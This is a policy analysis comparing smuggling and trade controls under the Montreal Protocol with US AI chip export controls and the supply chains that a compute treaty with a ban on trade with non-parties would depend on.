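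The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice* reported in 1997 that officials had confiscated 1.5 million pounds of CFCs since 1994, while at least 20 million pounds had entered the United States illegally in 1996 alone. The seizures were therefore less than 8 per cent of one year's smuggling. By then, much of the traffic had moved from Florida to the Mexican border.

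By 1999 the authorities had made 662 seizures totalling two million pounds, or about 900 tonnes, and 133 of them had led to criminal cases, according to ACHR News' *Buying, Selling Black Market CFCs*. The Environmental Investigation Agency counts 119 defendants who pleaded guilty or whom courts convicted between 1998 and the middle of 2003. They faced $40 million in fines, $30 million in restitution and 76 years in prison, an average of about eight months each. (The agency also dates the 900 tonnes of seizures to those years, but since the trade press had reported the same total by 1999, it probably covers the whole campaign.)

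The Environmental Investigation Agency calls the American prosecutions an effective deterrent, and Brack and Hayman agree that smuggling into the United States appeared to decline. The prosecutions probably contributed to the decline, since a refrigerant dealer with a legitimate business has a lot to lose from a conviction. But demand was also falling as owners scrapped or converted their old cars.

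### Parties smuggled to other parties

Smugglers also commonly disguised new CFCs as recycled ones. The treaty does not count recycled material as production, because the negotiators wanted people to recover old refrigerant instead of venting it. New and recycled CFC-12 are the same colourless gas, so a customs officer cannot tell them apart without a laboratory test.

In 1995 a British company obtained a European licence to import 2,000 tonnes of recycled CFCs from Russia. The Environmental Investigation Agency considers this amount implausible, because Russian factories were still making new CFCs and nobody there had a reason to collect used ones. The shipments reached Britain with papers listing Latin America or the Caribbean as their destination, but traders diverted them to the United States. The Independent, a British newspaper, found that the European Commission had permitted 500 tonnes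 of Russian CFCs to enter Britain in one year, but trade statistics showed 3,800 tonnes after six months.

The German company Taifun imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons from China over three years, using papers that named a legal substitute. It told customers that the chemicals came from German military stockpiles. A Belgian buyer became suspicious when cylinders arrived with Chinese markings. Tests found no impurities, which meant the contents could not have been recycled, and the buyer went to the authorities. In 2001 Taifun's director received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000.

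When developing countries had to freeze their own use in 1999, smugglers began supplying them as well. India charged a 54 per cent tariff on imported CFCs and Nepal charged 5 per cent, so traders shipped CFCs through Indian ports to Nepal and carried them back into India in small loads, often on handcarts. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimates that 880 tonnes entered India this way between early 1999 and mid-2000, equal to 12 per cent of India's annual consumption. Most of it came from European factories that were still producing for developing countries' "basic domestic needs".

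The United States, Russia, China, India, Nepal and the European countries in these cases were all parties to the protocol. None of the few states still outside it in 1997 was a significant producer, so even perfect enforcement of the non-party ban would have stopped very little of the smuggling.

Some of the terms that made membership attractive also helped smugglers. The grace period kept factories open in China and India, and the supply allowance kept some open in Europe. Both also created a large legal trade in which smugglers could hide illegal shipments. The OECD concluded that smuggling would be harder to control while countries had different phase-out dates. It added that complete bans also provoke illegal trade, so a single deadline would not have ended the problem.

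### Licences, and a ban on exports by parties in breach

In September 1997 the parties agreed to an amendment that added two articles on trade among themselves. UNEP's *Annex IV* (1997) contains the text. Article 4B requires each party to license its imports and exports of new, used, recycled and reclaimed controlled substances. Parties had until 1 January 2000 to start licensing, or three months after the article took effect for them if that was later. Developing countries could wait until 2002 for methyl bromide and 2005 for HCFCs.

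Licences can expose the transit fraud if the two governments compare them. Suppose a British exporter has a licence to send 100 tonnes to Honduras. If British officials ask Honduras and find that nobody there has a licence to import it, they can stop the shipment. But Article 4B does not require them to ask. The OECD points out that the article also does not require the importing government to be told of each shipment and agree to it first. Nor does the article make unlicensed trade illegal, so governments have to do that in their own laws.

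Under UNEP's *Article 4A*, a party that still cannot stop producing a chemical after its phase-out date, despite taking "all practicable steps", must ban exports of used, recycled and reclaimed stocks of that chemical, except for destruction. This rule makes sense in light of the Russian case, because while a country's factories are still making new CFCs, any exports it labels as recycled are suspect. The ban spares customs officers from having to test them.

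Russia had already restricted its exports in July 1996, allowing them only to developing parties and a group of former Soviet states. Article 4A made a similar rule general, but it relies on the government in breach to control its own exporters. Its literal wording also covers only a party that has tried to stop production and failed, so a party that has not tried would fall under the treaty's ordinary non-compliance procedure.

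### Did the new rules work?

The evidence that the new rules reduced smuggling is mixed. Smuggling had probably peaked by the time the parties agreed on them, and by October 2001 only 63 parties had ratified the amendment. Brack and Hayman say licensing should have been in the treaty from the beginning.

Closing factories may have mattered more. Russia was due to stop producing CFCs by the end of 2000 under an initiative for which the World Bank raised money, and the Multilateral Fund paid China to close its CFC plants by 2007 instead of 2010. Brack and Hayman thought cutting supply was possibly the cheapest way to control the illegal trade. The European Union also banned most sales and uses of CFCs, which made it harder for smugglers to find customers.

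Licences did not stop false labelling. In 2005 a Chinese exporter told undercover investigators that it had used up its export licence but could ship CFC-12 in the packaging of a legal substitute, and that it had done so many times before. EFCTC cites a 2006 UNEP estimate that smugglers were taking up to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs a year into developing countries.

Checks between governments have had clearer results. Since 2006, importing and exporting countries have been able to ask each other about a shipment before they license it, under a voluntary arrangement known as informal prior informed consent. In the cases reported for one customs award in 2019, which involved 11 countries, these inquiries had prevented more than 2,000 tonnes of illegal trade. That is more than twice what the American authorities had seized by 1999. A 2006 study for the parties recommended making the checks formal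 and extending licences to goods in transit. The parties supported the study's medium- and long-term proposals in principle in 2007, but they never carried out most of its recommendations.

Governments also report little of what they find. Between 2002 and early 2023, 46 parties told the treaty's secretariat about 559 cases of illegal trade, totalling about 1,781 tonnes. Over roughly the same period, the Environmental Investigation Agency used public reports to count 638 seizures totalling 5,866 tonnes in 73 countries. The parties ask only for "fully proved" cases, which may explain part of the difference. The agency says the difference exists because most governments do not take the reporting seriously.

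### New CFC-11 in the air after 2012

A licence applies only to goods that cross a border, so factories that make a banned chemical and sell it in the same country do not need one. The parties rely on that country's government to find such factories. In May 2018 scientists reported significantly more CFC-11 in the atmosphere than there should have been, given that the treaty had banned its production worldwide since 2010.

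Scientists can estimate emissions without knowing who is responsible, because CFC-11 breaks down slowly and at a fairly well-known rate. The calculation is

emissions in a year = amount destroyed in the year + change in the amount in the air

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a CFC and sunlight destroys 2 per cent of it a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If nobody emitted any more, the total would fall by 100,000 tonnes that year. If it falls by only 40,000 tonnes, 60,000 tonnes must have entered the air.

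Emissions of CFC-11 do not by themselves prove that someone is making it, because old insulating foam and refrigerators leak it for decades. This leakage should gradually decline as the old stock empties, but after 2012 global emissions rose by roughly a quarter, or about 13,000 tonnes a year. New production was the most likely explanation, unless people had suddenly begun to destroy old foam and equipment much faster.

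Stations in South Korea and Japan helped locate the source. They recorded brief peaks of CFC-11 when the wind blew from particular directions, and researchers used weather models to trace the air's path. The researchers found that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The origin of the rest is less certain, because large parts of the world were too far from any suitable station.

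By the time the researchers published this result, the Environmental Investigation Agency had contacted foam companies in ten Chinese provinces, and 18 of the 21 it interviewed had confirmed that they used CFC-11 as their main agent for making foam. Even earlier, in 2016, a report by environmental officials in Shandong had warned that the foam industry was still using large amounts of illegally produced CFC-11, a problem that the treaty's own reporting system had failed to detect for years.

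China responded with a nationwide enforcement campaign, and emissions fell quickly. The 2022 scientific assessment put them at about 45,000 tonnes, plus or minus 10,000, in both 2019 and 2020, and suggested that most of the unexpected emissions had ended. The measurements exposed the breach and later showed other governments that China's campaign was having an effect.

About six years passed, however, between the start of the increase in CFC-11 emissions and the publication of the finding. Atmospheric monitoring also works only because CFC-11 eventually escapes into the air, which may take decades if it is sealed in a foam panel. Factories must therefore have produced more than the measurements could detect at the time. The parties have since asked for better coverage by monitoring stations.

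### HFCs smuggled into the European Union

Smugglers have also moved into HFCs, the greenhouse gases that replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals. The European Union began to reduce its supply of HFCs in 2015, before the Kigali Amendment. It gives companies quotas measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weight each gas by its warming effect. A tonne of the refrigerant R-404A, for example, uses 3,922 tonnes of quota, so smugglers have a particular reason to trade it.

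As the EU approached a 37 per cent cut in HFC supply in 2018, prices peaked at six to thirteen times their 2015 level. HFCs from China entered the EU illegally through Russia and Ukraine in the north-east and Turkey and Albania in the south-east. When Poland and Bulgaria tightened their checks, Romania became an important point of entry.

EFCTC's *The Biggest Black Market You've Never Heard Of* (2020) estimates that HFCs equivalent to 15 million tonnes of carbon dioxide were probably heading for the EU's black market. The estimate is based on an increase in trade that normal market growth could not explain. Research for EFCTC by the consultancy Oxera found a sharp rise in Chinese exports to the EU's neighbours, but some of the extra imports may have stayed in those countries. EFCTC's members also have an interest in a high figure because they lose sales to smugglers.

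Between 2018 and 2020, European authorities seized more than 918 tonnes of HFCs, equivalent to over 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2022, authorities in an operation led from Spain arrested 27 people and seized another 111 tonnes of HFCs and ozone-depleting chemicals, worth €11 million. Some documents falsely listed the gas as in transit through Valencia to Jordan, the same disguise smugglers used in Miami in the 1990s.

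The Kigali Amendment's ban on trade with non-parties would not have prevented this smuggling, even if it had been in force, because an importer without a quota breaks EU law wherever the gas comes from. Low penalties are a more immediate weakness. In 2020 a representative of Koura, an HFC producer, estimated that a smuggler could make €200,000 from one shipment into the EU, while the fine could be as low as €5,000.

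## Who makes AI chips, and who could supply a non-party

CFC smugglers in the 1990s could buy from factories in China, India, Russia and several European countries. Anyone supplying AI chips to a non-party would have far fewer sellers to choose from. American companies design nearly all AI chips, and making them takes factories, memory and machines from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. China is the exception, because it has its own designers and factories, and it might stay outside an agreement.

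### How companies make an accelerator

| Step | What happens | Main companies outside China | Main Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers work out the circuits | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (United States) | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Fabrication | A factory prints the circuits on silicon wafers | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Memory makers stack chips so that data can move in and out quickly | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, XMC |
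| Packaging | A factory joins processor and memory in one unit | TSMC (Taiwan) | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| Lithography machines | Equipment makers build the machines that print the circuits | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon and Canon (Japan) for older types | None for the most advanced chips |

The world's stock of accelerators had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, counted chips from Huawei and the four American designers in the table. It estimates that Huawei produced about 710,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025, so the American companies designed more than 95 per cent of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their theoretical peak performance on 8-bit operations, and most of its estimates could be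 wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

TSMC does over 60 per cent of all contract chipmaking and nearly 90 per cent of the most advanced kind, according to International Business Times Australia. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a business-news ranking of chip companies.

Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia implies that Chinese makers account for only about 1 per cent of the world's HBM output in 2026 and about 6 per cent in 2028. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the rest. For 2026, Epoch assumes that Nvidia uses 52 per cent of the world's HBM, and estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers. Huawei takes most of what those makers produce, so their total output is only a little more than Huawei's supply from them. The 2028 share comes from the same calculation with Epoch's figures for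 that year.

Packaging is the step in chipmaking where China is strongest. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work there for decades, and Chinese firms can still import most of the tools for bonding chips on top of one another. At Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, China's share of sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter.

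Lithography is the most concentrated step. Only ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The United States has tried to keep ASML's advanced equipment out of China, as UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* notes. SMIC therefore uses older machines and has to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese companies to produce their own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

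No state in this chain could easily supply a non-party by itself. South Korea comes closest, because Samsung fabricates chips and makes HBM, but Samsung's factories use Dutch machines and the country has no designer on Nvidia's scale. A government that wanted to defy the ban would therefore need help from companies in other member states.

The members would still have to agree on what to withhold. Japan and the Netherlands had introduced their own controls on chip technology for China by early 2023. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls this a political success but notes that the two countries never matched every American rule, such as the ban on citizens working in advanced Chinese chip factories. Controls on the machines that etch vertical channels through stacked chips also differ, covering the American supplier Lam Research but not its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron.

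### What China makes

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their total computing power would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. That would still be almost five times Huawei's 2024 output of about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

Nearly half of this year's output depends on foreign memory. The last column of the table shows Epoch's unit estimates multiplied by each chip's rated performance relative to an H100, which is about 0.5 for the Ascend 950 series and 0.8 for the older 910C.

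| Huawei chip, 2026 | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM type, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The figures for the newer chips are lower partly because Huawei built them from smaller pieces of silicon, probably to get more working chips from each SMIC wafer. Epoch calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's total production at 200,000 chips in 2025, while Epoch estimated 800,000, but the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

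Memory is the main limit on China's production of AI chips. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, would add to that. Smuggling ten times the Chinese supply of HBM, at a cost of more than $40 billion, would still raise Huawei's output to only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

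Fabrication is a smaller obstacle than it was. The Decoder reports that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) made by TSMC, and that these supplied much of its production in 2024 and 2025. American rules announced in November 2026 bar Chinese designers from using TSMC's or Samsung's factories, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. In 2025 the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. But SMIC is slow. JP Morgan, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated that turning a wafer into a finished Ascend processor takes about eight months, compared with around three months for similar chips at TSMC.

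Huawei's 950DT performs 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips, up to 8,192 in a system due at the end of 2026, while Nvidia links 72 in a rack. Huawei's software is also less mature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they still could not complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers still mostly train their models on Nvidia chips and then run them on Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). This reliance on Nvidia matters for a compute cap, which limits training.

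Huawei says its next chip, the Ascend 960, will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and will double performance (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). Finishing the design earlier would not by itself give Huawei more memory for the chips.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, sold about 110,000 accelerators in 2025 and aims for 500,000 in 2026. Its main chip has about a quarter of an H100's computing power, so 500,000 chips at that level would equal about 130,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware points out that Cambricon needs the same SMIC wafers and scarce HBM as Huawei.

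### Chinese exports are small so far

In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) counted every Ascend chip as Chinese-owned because it had no evidence of significant sales abroad. Malaysia's government is considering Huawei's Ascend 910C for a $494 million project to give the country more control over national data. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* says that choosing it would be the first known case of a foreign government officially picking Chinese accelerators over American ones. Huawei also wants to build a data centre for Egypt's government, and the Trump administration has been working on a counterbid.

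The Malaysian project would be small next to Huawei's output. Even if the whole budget went on 950DT chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch assumes, it would buy about 25,000, or some 20,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than 2 per cent of what Huawei will make in 2026.

Chinese customers want far more chips than Huawei can produce. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in one data centre, half of Epoch's estimate for this year's production. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60 per cent, blaming tight supplies of components. It therefore has little commercial reason to look for customers abroad, but Beijing backs a campaign to export Chinese AI technology, so some chips may go to foreign governments for political reasons.

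### Did export controls slow the industry or hasten it?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China for several years. Analysts disagree about whether the restrictions held back China's chipmakers or helped them.

Epoch AI takes the first view, attributing much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls, which limit its access to HBM, advanced lithography machines, and the factories that could make faster processors. On this account, the controls have made Huawei's progress slower and more expensive but have not stopped it.

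Most of the evidence for the second view comes from sales. In 2025 the United States blocked Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip designed for China. Cambricon's revenue grew more than fivefold that year, and Epoch thinks the block probably helped. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, and Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

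Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that Chinese companies adapt to restrictions, citing DeepSeek, which released a strong model at a much lower price than its American competitors. This example is better evidence about AI models than about chips, and Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

Beijing might have protected its chipmakers in any case. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) examines the American decision in January 2026 to license sales to China of the H200, a much better Nvidia chip than the H20. The licences could have allowed China to buy nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Beijing reportedly approved imports selectively and made some buyers purchase Chinese chips as well. Tang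 and Tran conclude that reopening sales did not appear to change China's drive for self-sufficiency.

Restrictions on finished chips probably sent Chinese customers to Huawei and Cambricon, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines probably limited how much those companies could make. The limits on production seem to matter more for now, since Huawei has more orders than it can fill. Over time, the extra revenue from these customers will help Chinese firms build the factories they lack. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, puts Beijing's main chip investment fund at close to $100 billion and warns that relying too much on restrictions encourages alternative supply chains.

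A treaty that banned only the export of finished accelerators to non-parties would help China's chipmakers if China stayed outside it. They would gain customers in every other non-party, and nothing in the treaty would limit what they could make. To prevent that, the parties would also have to withhold high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment. The Montreal Protocol was weakest on this point, since it only required parties to discourage exports of production technology.

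### How much could each coalition withhold?

Suppose first that the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands join an agreement and China does not. The share of world supply they could withhold is

share withheld = coalition's output ÷ (coalition's output + output elsewhere)

This estimate counts only Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents as the coalition's output for 2026. It leaves out Google, Amazon and AMD, so it understates the coalition's share. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of Chinese production, so Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents imply a Chinese total of 1.1 million. The coalition's share is then 23 ÷ 24.1, or about 95 per cent. At the top of Epoch's range, Huawei's output equals 6 per cent of Nvidia's, and the coalition's share falls to 93 per cent.

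| Assumptions | Without China | With China |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, median estimates | At least 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 2026, highest estimate for Huawei | About 93% | Nearly 100% |
| 2028, China has only its own HBM | About 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 79–85% | Nearly 100% |

The 2028 row compares Nvidia's forecast output of nearly 100 million H100-equivalents with about 1.5 million from China. It leaves out Chinese chips with slower memory, so the coalition's true share would be somewhat lower. The last row uses assumptions that deliberately favor China. It takes an Epoch scenario in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, adds half as much again for other Chinese designers, and assumes that Nvidia's output does not grow after 2028. Even then, the coalition would control about four-fifths of supply.

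If China joined the coalition, no large independent producer would remain outside it. A few small designers elsewhere might sell their own accelerators, but they would still need factories and memory from member states. Such a coalition would have to include both China and Taiwan, so it would need a way around the dispute over Taiwan's status, which kept Taiwan out of the Montreal Protocol.

China's membership adds only about five percentage points to the members' share of world supply in 2026, but if China stayed out, a country cut off from the other 95 per cent might still be able to buy enough chips to train a large model. If China sold a tenth of its output to one non-party, the buyer would have 110,000 H100-equivalents. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Huawei's software problems would reduce this total, perhaps by a lot.

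Non-parties would also keep the accelerators they already had, which Epoch thinks typically last three to six years. These chips would soon be a small part of the world's computing power, though, because Nvidia's output in 2026 alone exceeds the whole stock counted in January.

### CFCs were easier to make and easier to replace

CFCs were much harder than AI chips to withhold from a country determined to have them. They were cheap, and a plant could make them from common industrial chemicals with well-known technology. South Korea and China expanded their output quickly, and factories in eastern China probably made CFC-11 in secret after 2012. A new entrant's CFC-12 worked as well as DuPont's, but Huawei has to keep up with Nvidia, whose products improve every year. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

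A country that lost its CFC supply could eventually turn to substitutes, but nothing comparable has replaced accelerators for training AI. The closest thing to a substitute is a better training method. Egan reports that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a country with a fixed stock of chips could train an equally capable model in two years' time with an eighth of the computation.

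With better training methods, a non-party could reach today's most advanced capabilities without buying another chip, though it would not necessarily catch up with companies inside the agreement, which would benefit from the same methods. Substitutes for CFCs also weakened the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, but they made joining cheaper. Better training methods would weaken a chip ban without giving non-parties the same reason to join, because they could use those methods just as well outside the agreement.

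## US chip export controls: restrictions by country without a treaty

The United States already decides, country by country, who may buy advanced AI chips. This is the closest existing practice to a ban on trade with non-parties, although the United States acts without a treaty and does not ask buyers to limit the models they train. Most of its conditions concern China, for example whether a buyer uses Chinese equipment or might pass the chips on. The US experience can still show how host states respond to conditions on chip access, and how much it matters that a single government sets those conditions.

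### The first controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The aim was to keep foreign military and intelligence services from using AI for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). (The bureau is the part of the department that runs export controls.)

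Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only shipments from American ports would have missed most of them. The United States covers these chips through its "foreign direct product rule", which extends its controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

A year later the department extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, partly to stop Chinese companies from buying through them, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The new group included states in the Middle East and Central Asia. Companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo now needed a licence wherever they took delivery.

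In 2024 the department offered data centres in the restricted countries an easier way to get chips. An approved data centre could receive them under a general authorisation, within limits on type and quantity, if it disclosed its customers and let American officials inspect the site, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. The host government might also have to give assurances. A compute cap would need similar site inspections. The department abolished the scheme in November 2026.

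### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration published a rule that required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Officials would judge applications by the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient accepted. The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters, or weights, of the most advanced closed models.

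*The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes how the rule divided the world into three groups.

| Group | Who was in it | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | A small set of states | Almost no restrictions |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | Limited quantities, with ways to obtain more |
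| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia and others | The existing ban continued |

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines, were all in the first group. The quotas therefore applied to countries that could not easily retaliate by withholding something the chip industry needed.

Each middle-group country could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027. The limit rose to 100,000 if the country's government signed an agreement with the United States that adopted American technology standards and protections. Even 50,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can complete about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A treaty with a compute cap below that level would have to allow non-parties far fewer chips.

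A company in the middle group could buy about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought this was too many, because one buyer could set up several shell companies and collect an allowance for each. Thirty shell companies could have bought 51,000 H100-equivalents in a year, slightly more than a country's basic quota. They suggested reducing the allowance to about 300.

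Large cloud companies could exceed the national limits if they met strict security and reporting requirements and became "Universal Validated End Users". They could then place up to 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and up to 25 per cent across the whole group. A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have put up to 70,000 in India and up to 250,000 across the middle group. American companies also had to keep most of their chips in the United States. The rule still barred the very largest data centres from much of the world.

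The conditions resembled a treaty's in that governments and companies knew in advance what they would get for cooperating. But the rule did not mention any way for a country to move from the middle group to the group of close allies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted Washington to say openly that such moves were possible, partly to reduce the impression that it meant to exclude poorer countries for good. They also advised against specifying the exact reforms required, since that would give away bargaining power.

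India and Israel complained about their classification. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected to the whole design, calling it a quota system on "mainstream computing products" that applied regardless of how customers would use them (SIA 2025). Its members stood to lose sales, but some foreign customers had the same complaint.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody learned whether governments would have signed agreements to double their quotas.

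### What replaced it

For the next eighteen months, the regulations still required a licence for advanced chips everywhere, but the department told exporters that it would enforce this only for certain groups of countries and for companies based in countries under arms embargoes. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries affected at about 40. A buyer in Brazil or Malaysia generally needed no licence, and the quotas no longer applied.

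The administration formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. The new regulation adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences, with an exception for certain American companies. The Commerce Department considers these five unusually likely to let chips reach China. The regulation also lets the department add more countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

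The other main change is that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing speed. That is roughly 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

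It is unclear whether the department has the legal power to do this. It used to advise that renting out computing capacity was outside the export rules, and it supported a bill in Congress that would have extended them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the department thought it needed a new law. The official announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the law firm takes as evidence of a split within the government. A chip treaty that relied on the same regulations would share their legal weaknesses unless Congress passed a separate law.

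### H200 sales to China

Meanwhile, the United States had loosened its controls on China itself. Until January 2026, the department presumed it would refuse any application to send advanced chips there. It now considers applications case by case for chips up to a certain speed, including Nvidia's H200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for these sales to China. The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for American customers. Its total shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half the number it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

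Because of the test, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. Tang and Tran say the department required this so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. They also doubt that American officials can check who uses the chips once they are in China.

A Chinese company that wants H200 chips for a data centre in China can have its application considered on its merits, but the US Commerce Department still presumes refusal if the data centre is in another country.

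If the Montreal Protocol's Article 4 had governed these chips and China had been a non-party, no party could have sold them to China at any tariff. The H200 decision is a fair example of the temptation to sell that a treaty would have to overcome. China had not changed its AI policy in return, but selling was profitable and the administration argued that it would support American leadership in AI.

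### What the United Arab Emirates promised and received

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the best-documented case of a host state that obtained chips by meeting American conditions. It is wealthy and wants to become a major centre for AI. Its leading AI company, G42, used to work with Huawei. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a member of its royal family, so a promise by the company is close to a promise by the state.

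| Date | Emirati commitments | American decisions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | | Required licences for advanced chips |
| 2024 | G42 promised to stop buying Chinese equipment and to sell its stakes in Chinese companies | Encouraged Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, and named the UAE a Major Defense Partner |
| 2025 | The UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, and agreed to terms against the diversion of technology | Signed a technology agreement in May, and approved chips for G42 in November |
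| July 2026 | G42 and its subsidiary Core42 must become US companies or reapply | Ended the licence requirement for the government and for approved companies |

The approval in November 2025 allowed G42 to buy chips with the computing power of 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that Humain, a Saudi company, got the same amount. If a GB300 has even 1.5 times the computing power of an H100, G42's approval alone equals more than 52,000 H100s. That exceeds the basic three-year quota that the diffusion rule would have set for the whole country. The UAE therefore seems to have done better by negotiating than it would have under the published limits, at least without an agreement to double its quota.

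The July 2026 change went further, letting Emirati government agencies and eight American companies operating in the country, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, obtain advanced chips without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that G42 and Core42 got the same access for only 270 days. They must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. Other Emirati companies need individual approval, through a process that National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls "undefined". The November 2026 rule kept this arrangement.

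### Did the chips change anyone's policy?

G42's break with Huawei is the clearest evidence that the export controls influenced foreign companies' choice of suppliers. NDTV Profit reports that G42's promise to sell its Huawei interests "cleared the way" for its partnership with Microsoft. Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. Both companies wanted American chips, needed licences to get them, and gave up a Chinese supplier that Washington wanted them to avoid.

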